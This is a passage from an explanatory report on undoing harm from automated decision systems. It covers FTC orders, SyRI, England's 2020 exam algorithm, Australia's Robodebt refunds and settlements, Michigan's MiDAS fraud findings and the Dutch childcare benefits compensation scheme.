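A better deletion order would start with an inventory of every model trained on the data, every later model built from those models, and every customer that received one. An independent inspector could compare the inventory with training logs and backups. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told CyberScoop that a company without such records may have to delete more than it otherwise would.

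### The FTC's change of policy

The FTC has since become much less willing to restrict AI products. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order banning Rytr, the company behind an AI writing tool, from offering a service that writes customer reviews. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew customers were using it to deceive people. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, which is suspicious, but the FTC was right that the complaint identified no victim.

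That reasoning would not undermine the FTC's facial recognition case against Rite Aid, where the complaint described real people whom employees had searched or thrown out. A similar case still seems less likely today. The Rite Aid case rested on unfair treatment of customers, not on false advertising, and *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the FTC as still pursuing false claims about AI products while retreating from restrictions on the products themselves. DiResta was one of Rite Aid's lawyers, but the FTC's recent cases fit his description.

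An order against false advertising does much less for people who receive wrong decisions than an order to stop, change or delete the system. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and allegedly exaggerated its accuracy. The FTC's final order bars the company from making false or unsupported claims. A vendor of hiring software under the same order could keep selling a bad product as long as it advertised the product honestly.

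Deletion has also lost favour. In March 2026 FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026) noted in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that the FTC's settlements with OkCupid and Disney required no deletion. Clarifai nonetheless deleted OkCupid's photos.

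The FTC may also discourage some repairs. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A vendor that adjusted its scores to satisfy a state regulator might therefore risk a federal case. DiResta says a clear and prominent disclosure would reduce that risk.

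The FTC has kept its legal powers, but companies now have less reason to accept a ban or a deletion order in a settlement. An order may also last only as long as the commissioners support it, because they can reopen it when they believe the public interest requires it. People who want a harmful system stopped in the United States will probably have more success with state attorneys general and private lawsuits.

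### SyRI and the 2020 exam grades

In 2020 two European governments abandoned automated systems, one after years of secrecy and a long lawsuit, the other within days.

The Dutch system SyRI combined records from many public bodies to flag people for investigation over benefit, tax or employment fraud. Authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods. The government said the software did not learn from data by itself, but kept the risk model secret, so outsiders could not check this claim. Authorities did not automatically tell people that they had been flagged.

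Civil liberties groups, a trade union and two writers challenged the law behind SyRI, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they could not verify how the system worked and held that the law had too few safeguards for such an intrusion. They did not need to find that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, so the government's secrecy about the system weakened its case. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI, more than five years after the law had come into force.

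The government cancelled England's 2020 school exams because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, instead calculated grades with a statistical formula, not machine learning. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. For large classes, the formula mostly ignored the estimates. It took the school's results from previous years, adjusted them for the current students' earlier exam performance, and assigned the resulting grades by rank. The best chemistry student at a school where nobody had recently received the top grade could therefore miss it however good she was. Very small classes kept their teachers' estimates, which helped private schools because they have more small classes.

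Students received their A-level grades, which universities use for admission, on Thursday 13 August. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. After protests and threats of legal action, the government abandoned the formula on Monday 17 August. Students then received the teacher's estimate or the formula's grade, whichever was higher.

Several things made this correction so fast. Hundreds of thousands of students saw their results on the same day, so they could immediately compare them and protest together. Each student could also ask her school for the teacher's estimate and compare it with the official grade. Ofqual had already collected these estimates, so ministers could replace the grades without running new exams. Scotland had just reversed a similar policy, and universities were about to fill their places.

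The contrast with SyRI suggests that visible harm was especially important. The Dutch government could also fall back on investigating fraud without SyRI, but the people affected could not see what the system had done to them. Pi and colleagues also say that visible harm, public coalitions and available alternatives shape the outcome, though none is enough on its own.

The replacement grades were not especially accurate, because teachers had been generous. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Some students had also lost their university places over the weekend and had to wait a year, and many more would have lost theirs if the correction had been slower. The reversal was still right, because a generous estimate of a student's own work is a fairer basis for a decision than her school's past results.

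### How an order fails

An order can fail because its wording is too narrow. The Rytr order covered services dedicated to or marketed for writing reviews, so a general writing assistant that produced reviews on request would seem to fall outside it. An order is safer if it defines the banned system by what it does to people, such as "any software that selects claimants for a fraud investigation", rather than by its name or method.

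An agency may also bring back much the same system under a new legal basis or name. In 2018 a judge in Arkansas stopped the state from using an algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care, because officials had not properly consulted the public before adopting it. The state quickly reintroduced it under an emergency rule, and the judge blocked that too. In the Netherlands, parliament later passed a wider law on data sharing between authorities, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". The law is aimed largely at organised and financial crime, so it differs from the old system, but it raises some of the same concerns about secret profiling. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat the period after a victory as a separate stage and keep up the pressure.

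A deletion order is hard to enforce against a company with no office or assets in the regulator's jurisdiction. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search tool from photos on the internet, has not paid fines imposed under the GDPR, and it has no EU office or assets for the authorities to seize.

An order may leave people with nothing in place of the system. An agency that cannot process claims by hand will ask for more time, and a judge who fears a backlog may grant it. The order should therefore specify what happens in the meantime. In Idaho's home care case, the court kept people's budgets at their earlier, higher levels while the dispute over the formula continued. The state paid for the delay, so it had a reason to resolve the dispute quickly.

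## Reversing the decisions and refunding the money

Switching off a faulty system leaves its old decisions in force. People are still held to debts they never owed until the agency cancels the decisions and refunds the money it took. Two large attempts to do this followed Australia's Robodebt scheme and MiDAS, a system that the US state of Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. Both systems used rule-based automation rather than machine learning.

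### The order of work

A full reversal takes seven steps:

1. Halt collection, including deductions from benefits, seizures of tax refunds and the work of private debt collectors.
2. Define the affected group by the fault that the decisions share, not by who complained.
3. Find the records, including those of former claimants and people who have died.
4. Decide whether to reverse all the decisions automatically or review them one by one.
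5. Refund the money with interest.
6. Correct any false information that went to other organisations.
7. Tell everyone affected, including people who never complained.

Halting collection comes first because the other steps can take years. In December 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency told Grant Bauserman that he had obtained benefits by fraud and owed US$19,910. He appealed on time through the agency's website. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, while the appeal was still pending. That September it declared its decisions "null and void" and returned the money.

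Finding the records is hard because agencies rarely store the reason for a decision in a form they can search. In Australia, the benefits agency, Services Australia, did not organise its files by the distinctions that mattered in court, so staff had to inspect records by hand. An agency that stores the rule and the software version beside each decision could do much of this work with a single search.

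A refund without interest leaves people out of pocket. At 5% simple interest, someone who went without A$2,000 for three years should get another A$300. A refund also doesn't correct what other organisations believe about the person. Employers who had to hand over part of a worker's wages know that the state claimed a debt, and prosecutors may have opened a case. Michigan dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017 (Michigan Public, 2017). In the EU, Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects someone's data to report the correction to everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

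### How averaging invented debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, relied on tax records that showed only a person's total pay over a longer period. The software divided the total evenly into fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported.

Suppose, with simplified rates, that Mia earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly reporting no earnings. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights at A$500 each. She may earn A$150 a fortnight before her benefit starts to fall, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. The software therefore calculates that the agency overpaid her by 0.5 × (500 − 150) = A$175 a fortnight. Over her 13 fortnights on benefits,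 this adds up to a debt of A$175 × 13 = A$2,275, although she owes nothing.

Suppose Tom earns A$500 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefits in the same 13 fortnights as Mia and reports no earnings. His tax record is identical to hers, but he does owe A$2,275. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay, but many people who claim benefits have casual or seasonal work. Nobody can tell Tom from Mia by the tax record alone, which later made it hard to decide who should get a refund.

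When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the person a letter asking for an explanation. Anyone who did not answer, or could not find payslips from several years earlier, received a debt. The government could then take the money from benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each.

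By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government did not apply those rulings to anyone else's debt. It also did not appeal to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

### From one test case to mass refunds

In November 2019, the government conceded a test case that Deanna Amato had brought with the support of a legal aid service. It agreed to a court declaration that her debt was invalid because the information behind it was not enough to show that she owed the money. It also announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

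The declaration covered only Amato's debt. Eight days earlier, the law firm Gordon Legal had started a class action for everyone else. In its February 2020 defence, the government accepted that averaging gave it no legal basis to claim a debt, but argued that it could keep the money of anyone who had in fact been overpaid, as Tom was. To apply that argument fairly, officials would have had to reconstruct the past earnings of hundreds of thousands of people.

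The government kept making this argument in court, but on 29 May 2020 it scrapped the scheme and promised to refund everyone. The promise covered about 470,000 debts, at an expected cost of A$721 million. Payments began on 27 July, and the agency reduced to zero any debt on which nothing had been paid. By mid-November it had refunded A$707.9 million, or 94% of the final total. It could work this fast because it only needed to know what it had collected from each person, including Tom and Mia, who both got their money back, and not what the person had actually earned.

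These refunds included nothing for the years people had gone without their money, so the class action became mainly a dispute about interest. The two sides settled on the first day of the trial, in November 2020, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. The government paid A$112 million, including the claimants' legal costs. About 394,000 people were eligible for a share, which came to less than A$300 each on average. Each person's share depended on how much the government had taken and how long it had kept the money.

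The settlement also made the refunds enforceable. About A$43 million in refunds was still outstanding when the two sides agreed terms. Murphy pointed out that the refund programme was only a political promise, which a government could change or withdraw. The court's declarations do not expire, so someone the programme missed because she was living abroad can still rely on them.

About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action received nothing. Many had answered a Robodebt letter with payslips or bank statements, and the agency had calculated their debts from those. Others had paid an averaged debt, but a later calculation from their real earnings showed they owed at least as much as they had paid. Murphy thought they would probably have lost at trial. Treating a debt based on real payslips differently from an averaged one is reasonable, but these people gave up their right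 to sue over the scheme and got no money in return. Murphy allowed those who had objected to the settlement to leave the class action and keep that right.

The arrangements for paying people were good. The accounting firm KPMG, paid by the government, had to check random samples of how Services Australia sorted people into groups and calculated their payments. Services Australia had to look for people's new addresses in other agencies' databases, telephone them, send them two text messages, and advertise on radio and social media. People who thought the agency had put them in the wrong group could complain to the agency and then to KPMG.

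The reversal was still incomplete in October 2022, when a new government dropped the debts of another 197,000 people, whose cases were under review.

### Why the court reopened the 2021 settlement

When Murphy approved the A$112 million, he thought the claims for anything beyond interest were weak. The evidence suggested that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but little of it showed that they had known it was unlawful.

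A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents gave the lawyers grounds to allege misfeasance in public office. An official commits this wrong by exceeding their powers while knowing that, or not caring whether, the act is unlawful and likely to cause harm.

In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal the settlement, more than three years after the court approved it. They argued that no judge who had seen the new documents could have found A$112 million reasonable. The appeal was never heard, because the government agreed at a mediation in July 2025 to pay more. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that Justice Jonathan Beach set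 aside the old settlement and approved a new one on 23 June 2026. No court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance, though Beach thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017 onwards.

The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the original A$112 million. The additional amount consists of A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average compensation is A$3,800 per person. This falls to about A$3,500 after deducting A$35 million for the company that financed the appeal and some much smaller payments.

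People who lost money to a false debt can take A$1,750 without proving anything further. Those who never paid, or who paid no more than they actually owed, can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss. Either group can ask for an individual assessment instead, which may pay much more but takes longer. In June the court expected the last fixed payments by February 2027 and the last individual ones by the end of July 2028. In September 2026, however, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that people would get their money before the end of the year.

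AAP News also reported that the government planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without such a law, compensation for a false benefit debt could reduce the recipient's benefits, and someone who failed to report it could owe the government money.

The first settlement got interest to people fairly quickly, but they gave up their other claims before anyone outside government had seen the most important evidence. It would have been better to settle the refunds and interest in 2020 and leave any claims about officials' conduct open. A government will resist this because it settles partly to end the whole dispute, but in this case the dispute continued even after the government paid A$112 million.

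### What Robodebt cost the government

The government expected its 2015 budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The table compares the money that came in with the main costs.

| Item | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Receipts by September 2019 | +785 |
| Running costs by September 2019 | −606 |
| Refunds | −751 |
| 2021 settlement | −112 |
| 2026 settlement, at its maximum | −548.5 |
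| Balance | −1,232.5 |

The figures do not all cover exactly the same debts and dates, and they leave out the costs of the Royal Commission, the government's own lawyers and processing the refunds. The loss of about A$1.2 billion is therefore a rough estimate, and probably a low one.

SBS News puts the cost much higher, at more than A$2.4 billion. That total matches the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts. If SBS News calculated it this way, the figure includes about A$1 billion that the government claimed but never collected, which is not really a cost because people did not owe the money.

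### Michigan's fraud accusations

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify people who had supposedly lied to obtain unemployment benefits. The system made many of its fraud findings without human involvement. The state then imposed penalties and took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

The state ended computer-only findings in August 2015 and later began to review the old ones. In the first batch of 22,427 cases it overturned 93%, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). After pressure from a congressman, Sander Levin, it extended the review to cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for the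 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

| How the state made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much they helped. But even when an investigator was involved, 44% of the findings failed on review, which is far too many for accusations of fraud. The agency has since said that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

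A person could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone. Someone who misunderstands a form may have to repay a benefit but should not also pay a fraud penalty.

Many of the errors resembled Robodebt's. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases that had involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter and concluded that the claimant had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

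The reviews led to US$20.8 million in refunds. In the batch of 6,872 cases, the agency owed a refund in only 13%. In many of the others, it owed nothing because it had never collected the penalty. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, called the total "a drop in the bucket" (Michigan Public, 2017). The state's fund for penalties and interest had grown from US$3.1 million to US$102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Some of that money came from people who had committed fraud, so the size of the fund doesn't show how much the state still owed.

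Bauserman and two others sued in 2015 for harm the refunds did not cover. For seven years, the state contested whether anyone could bring such a case.

The first dispute was over whether the claimants had sued in time. They had six months, and in 2017 an appeals court ruled that they had missed the deadline. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six months start when the state first takes someone's property. This meant the claims of Bauserman and Teddy Broe could go ahead, but Karl Williams was still too late.

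The state then argued that its constitution gave people no right to damages, and that they could use the ordinary procedure for benefit appeals. In July 2022 the Supreme Court rejected both arguments by four votes to three. It held that people can sue the state for money when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or there is another adequate remedy. A benefit appeal was not adequate because the claimants were complaining that the state had taken their property without a proper hearing, rather than asking for benefits. Two of the dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages.

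The dissenters had a reasonable concern, since the ruling exposes the state to claims the legislature never authorized. But the legislature had provided no remedy for people in Bauserman's position, and without damages the state would have risked little more than having to return the money it took.

Three months after the ruling, Michigan agreed to pay US$20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. Just over 3,000 people were due a share, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. That averages about US$6,600 each before any deduction for legal fees. Their lawyer told Bridge Michigan that all of them would receive more than they had lost.

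### Reversing everything or reviewing each case

An agency can sometimes avoid this choice by running a corrected rule on the data it already has. For example, a computer could in principle recalculate Universal Credit awards like Danielle Johnson's, because the data were accurate. This would not have worked for Robodebt or most of Michigan's errors, because the records did not show what people had earned in each fortnight or week.

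When that information is missing, mass reversal forgives some genuine debts, while individual review costs money and leaves some false debts in place. Which is better depends on how many of the debts are false. Suppose an agency has collected 100,000 debts of A$2,000 each. Reviewing a case costs A$400, and reviewers are right 90% of the time, whether the debt is genuine or false.

| Share of debts that are false | Genuine debts that mass reversal forgives | Genuine debts that review preserves | Cost of review | False debts that review leaves in place |
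|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | A$112m | A$100.8m | A$40m | A$8.8m (4,400 people) |
| 70% | A$60m | A$54m | A$40m | A$14m (7,000 people) |
| 93% | A$14m | A$12.6m | A$40m | A$18.6m (9,300 people) |

These shares match Michigan's results for cases with an investigator, for all cases and for the first batch. At 93%, review is not worth the money because it costs three times as much as the genuine debts it preserves. At 44%, review preserves A$60.8 million more than it costs, which is a lot of public money to give up. At 70%, it preserves A$14 million more than it costs, but the agency would also wrongly keep A$14 million from 7,000 people.

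Review is also slower, a disadvantage the table leaves out. Michigan's reviews ran through 2016 and into August 2017, while Australia refunded most of a far larger sum in under four months. An agency will not know at the start what share of the debts are false, but it can estimate that share from a random sample before deciding what to do with the rest.

The best argument for individual review is fairness. Tom hid his earnings and got a full refund, while someone who admitted the same mistake and repaid it under a lawful procedure got nothing back. But an agency that cancels every unlawful debt can claim the money again from someone like Tom if it finds proper evidence. It should do so by a fixed date, so that people do not spend years wondering whether they can keep their refunds.

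Michigan adopted a sensible compromise for findings based on averaged wages. It reversed a finding unless the employer supplied a week-by-week record of what the person had earned, which employers often failed to do. Missing evidence therefore counted against the agency, whereas under Robodebt it had counted against the claimant.

Mass reversal should be the default when the agency has taken money under an unlawful rule and its records cannot show who owed it. It works less well for benefits that a system has refused. Forgiving an old debt costs the state once, but approving 100,000 refused claims could mean paying ineligible people every month for years. Some claims also depend on facts about the individual, such as whether someone is too disabled to work, that no general rule can settle. Refused claims therefore need individual review, starting with the people in greatest need.

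### People who never get their money

In Australia's 2021 settlement, people did not have to apply. The agency worked out who was eligible and paid them if it had their bank details or an address for a cheque. For the 2026 settlement, the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) required people to register by 6 March 2026 or lose their claim. Beach later accepted people who registered by 15 May, but only about 34% of the group registered.

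Beach considered this rate neither impressive nor troubling, and noted that many of the people affected probably struggle with any bureaucracy. One objector had warned, with good reason, that these people were unlikely to realise they had to register, since they had not had to the first time. Registration makes sense for an individual assessment, because only the claimant can describe her losses, but there is much less reason to require it for the A$1,750 payment, which needs no proof beyond records the government already holds.

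However, the A$475 million fund could not have paid that amount to everyone. Giving A$1,750 to each of the 381,000 people who lost money to an averaged debt would have cost about A$667 million. The payments are this large partly because most people did not register. An automatic payment of about A$1,150 to all 381,000 would have used the same money and reached three times as many people, but left nothing extra for those with the worst losses.

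In Michigan, the claimants' lawyers received 9,989 submissions through their website, about three times the number of people who were eventually due a payment. Many of the other submissions probably came from people who were ineligible, because the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves. People the state had falsely accused of fraud got nothing if they had never paid.

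An agency can make a refund programme look complete by reporting that it has paid every valid claim. A better measure is the share of people on its own list of wrongful collections who have received their money. The agency should also check for uncashed cheques, returned letters and debt collectors still pursuing cancelled debts.

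## Compensating people for the harm that followed

A refund returns the money an agency took, but it does not repair the harm a person suffered while going without it. Suppose an agency wrongly deducts €250 a month from Leila's benefits for a year, and she falls behind on her rent and loses her flat. Two years later, the agency refunds the €3,000 with €300 in interest. By then Leila has paid €900 in court and collection fees, and her new flat costs €150 a month more than the old one, which adds up to €9,000 over five years. If she also became ill or split up with her partner, the refund does not compensate her for that either. Someone wrongly refused a flat or a job because of a bad score usually has no payment to get back.

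These losses are hard to compensate because the agency has no record of them and they can have several causes. Leila's landlord may have been planning to sell anyway, and her relationship may already have been in trouble.

### The main choices in a compensation scheme

| Choice | Options | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Flat sum, fixed rates for each kind of loss, individual calculation | Flat sums fail people with large losses; calculations take years |
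| Who decides | The agency at fault, an independent body, a court | Victims distrust the agency; other bodies depend on its files |
| Proof | The victim's account, documents, proof of what caused each loss | Old papers are missing; an unchecked account may be wrong |
| Time limits | For claiming, for deciding, or both | Agencies enforce the claimant's deadline and miss their own |
| Appeals | Internal review, independent panel, court | Appeals compete with first decisions for the same staff |
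| Other help | Debt relief, housing, health care, an apology | Quality varies from place to place |

If three people lost €5,000, €25,000 and €150,000, paying each of them €30,000 would cost only half of their combined losses and need almost no paperwork, but it would leave the person with the largest loss €120,000 short. Most large schemes therefore pay a flat sum and let people ask for more, as Australia did in its 2026 Robodebt settlement.

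What claimants have to prove matters just as much. Parents who sue the Dutch state have to prove that its actions caused their losses, according to a ministerial answer on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. A compensation scheme can require less proof. The Dutch scheme also pays parents whom the authorities may have treated lawfully but too harshly, as De Vries (2023), then the responsible junior minister, explained to parliament. Few schemes have been so generous, and the Dutch results show both the benefits and the drawbacks of that generosity.

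### What caused the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. For years, parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost of childcare, including their own share, had to repay the whole year's benefit.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers 80% of it, and a parent can prove she paid €9,500. A proportional rule would give her 80% of €9,500, or €7,600, so she would repay €400 of the €8,000 she received. Under the strict rule, she had to repay all €8,000 because she could not prove she had paid the remaining €500. Over several years, such debts could reach tens of thousands of euros. The authority also took the money out of families' other benefits and refused normal payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. The country's highest administrative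 court upheld the strict rule until October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

From 2013 the authority also used a risk-scoring model, trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored highly. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the data protection authority found that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also used nationality outside the model, for instance when looking for organised fraud.

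Nobody has measured how much of the harm came from each cause, but most of the financial damage probably came from the strict rule, because it determined how much parents had to repay. The model affected who was investigated. With a proportional rule, the authority would still have discriminated by using the model, but the parent in the example would have owed €400. Dropping only the model would have left other parents with the same ruinous debts. Some families were already in trouble before the model existed. Other investigations began when officials suspected a childcare agency and then stopped the benefits of its customers as a group.

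Eerenberg (2026), a junior finance minister, told parliament that the compensation scheme had recognised about 34,000 parents as having been victims of institutional bias in at least one year. This total doesn't show how many of those cases were due to the model, because it also includes parents whose benefits officials stopped after mass mailings asking for documents. The discrimination was real, but a fairer algorithm would have left the strict rule in place, so the common news description of the scandal as a case of a racist algorithm is incomplete.

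### The flat €30,000 and the full assessment

In December 2020 the government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. Parents could apply until the end of 2023. A caseworker first made a quick check, and parents who passed it received the €30,000. A caseworker then made a full assessment, examining the records for each year and taking down the parent's account of what had happened. Parents who turned out to be victims received an apology on behalf of the state.

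Under the full assessment, a parent generally gets back the benefit that was wrongly withheld. According to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), she also gets 25% of that amount for financial harm, and €500 for every half-year between the first bad news and the decision. If the total is below €30,000, she still gets €30,000.

For example, suppose the authority wrongly took €20,000 and the problem lasted ten years. Leaving aside interest, the parent receives €20,000 + €5,000 + (20 × €500) = €35,000. If the authority took €12,000 instead, the formula gives €25,000, so she receives the minimum. Another two years of delay would add €2,000 to the first award and nothing to the second, so the formula gives the state little reason to hurry.

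By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the scheme had recognised 43,753 of them. The average award was about €40,400, but about 61% of recipients got no more than €30,000. For many of these parents, the full assessment added nothing to the flat sum. They still had good reason to complete it, because only parents who do so can claim for further damage. Just 3,337 took the €30,000 and stopped there. The government could have saved a lot of time by letting parents who had passed the quick check claim further damage directly.

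The full assessment mattered much more to parents who had failed the quick check. It recognised 14,805 of them as victims, about a third of the total, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament. This may mean that the quick check was too strict or the full assessment too lenient.

Parents could also file an objection. Of the objections that led to a formal decision, 37% succeeded at least in part. Most of these changed the calculation or added a year that nobody had assessed, and only 92 parents who had been refused recognition gained it. In late 2025, an advisory panel took 21 weeks on average to give its opinion, although the agency is supposed to decide the whole objection within 12 weeks, or 18 with an extension.

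The courts tried to speed up the agency by setting deadlines for individual cases. By the end of 2025 they had set 17,937 deadlines, and the agency had missed 14,083 of them (79%). The agency has to pay the parent a penalty when it is late. In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. A penalty can push an agency to use its staff better, but it doesn't fix a shortage of trained caseworkers.

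### Claims for further damage

Parents whose losses exceed their award can claim for further damage, such as lost income or the forced sale of a house. An expert committee used to assess these claims one by one, so slowly that clearing the queue would have taken another ten to twenty years, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter from Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge of the scheme.

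Since December 2025 parents have been able to choose between two faster routes. They can enter their own losses in MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), the ministry's online service. Or they can go through SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien of the Netherlands, where they tell their story to a trained listener and the foundation works out the amount. Both routes use the same list of fixed rates for different kinds of harm, and both normally end in a settlement.

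A parent who uses MijnHerstel can start at once and may get an offer after a month, while SGH takes about three times as long and has a queue in some regions. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five parents choose SGH anyway. The finance ministry had expected more of them to prefer the faster service. But speed is probably not the parents' first concern, because the tax authority that ruined their families belongs to the same ministry, and many of them have been trying to get officials to listen for over a decade.

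SGH could not keep up with the claims. In September 2026 Moinat (2026), in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, asked ministers about a report in the newspaper Trouw that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH took up their claim. SGH was closing about 300 cases a month and needed to close at least 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. At 675 a month it would close about 10,000 cases in those fifteen months, but at 300 a month the same cases would take until the middle of 2029. Palmen set up a taskforce to speed up the work, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In October she repeated that the target was under pressure because of slow progress on both objections and claims, according to 1848.nl's copy of the letter to parliament,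 *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026).

| Measure | Latest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 | End of 2025 |
| Recognised victims | 43,753 | End of 2025 |
| Basic compensation paid | About €1.7 billion | End of 2025 |
| Total spending | About €6.9 billion | End of 2025 |
| Total budget | €11.6 billion | Set in 2025 |
| Claims for further damage | Over 20,000, with 26,000 expected | June 2026 |
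| Cases SGH closes each month | About 300, with 675 needed | September 2026 |

Basic compensation accounts for only a quarter of the spending. The rest includes debt relief, compensation for further damage, payments to children and former partners, local support and the cost of running the scheme.

Since July 2026, parents whose losses are too large for the fixed rates have been able to ask for an individual calculation, which is meant for losses such as high medical costs, a lost business or a lost home. The fixed rates largely spare a parent from proving what caused each loss, but for an individual calculation she has to show how large the loss was and that the benefits affair probably caused it. The state has good reason to check a claim for €300,000 more carefully than one for €3,000, but this means that the people with the largest losses face the hardest test, and someone who lost her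 home in 2013 may have lost her papers too. For the years in which the state held the relevant records, it would be fairer to make the state show that the affair did not cause the loss.

The deadline for further claims moved from March 2025 to July 2025, then to January 2026 and finally to 31 March 2026. Extending a deadline helps people who would have missed it, but it also makes people less likely to believe the next one. Parents with a recent assessment or an open objection have longer to apply. Another 286 parents applied in the two months after the deadline, and the agency must decide case by case whether to accept their claims.

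### Debts and practical help

A family with large debts could lose its €30,000 in compensation to creditors within days. The Dutch scheme therefore gave victims a one-year pause on debt collection, cancelled many of their debts to public bodies and paid off eligible private ones. By March 2026 it had dealt with 99% of the parents with public debts and given a decision to 99% of those who had applied for help with private debts.

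The rules on which debts are eligible can matter more than the award itself. One father owed €115,129.53 in child maintenance, of which a district court told the state to take over €12,361.53. The Council of State raised this to the full amount, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *De Staat moet de kinderalimentatieschuld van een toeslagengedupeerde volledig overnemen* (2026).

Municipalities offer parents help with housing, work, health, family problems and money. Some had waiting lists in late 2025 (Tweede Kamer, 2025). Under a bill the government sent to parliament in October 2026, parents would have to ask for this help by 31 August 2027 (Dagelijksestandaard.nl, *Toeslagenaffaire*, 2026). The bill also sets out the steps and time limits that municipalities and parents must follow, and gives parents abroad the same terms (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire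 verduidelijken*, 2026).

Parents who have moved abroad are harder to help. The scheme supports about 1,700 of them in 45 countries, half of them in Belgium. Dutch law cannot force a foreign creditor to pause collection. The Dutch government can exempt compensation from its own tax and benefit rules, but a foreign government may still treat the money as wealth and stop the parent's benefits.

### Payments to children

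Children of recognised victims receive between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on their age, without having to prove anything. The payment is meant to help them make a new start, so the amount is not based on what they lost.

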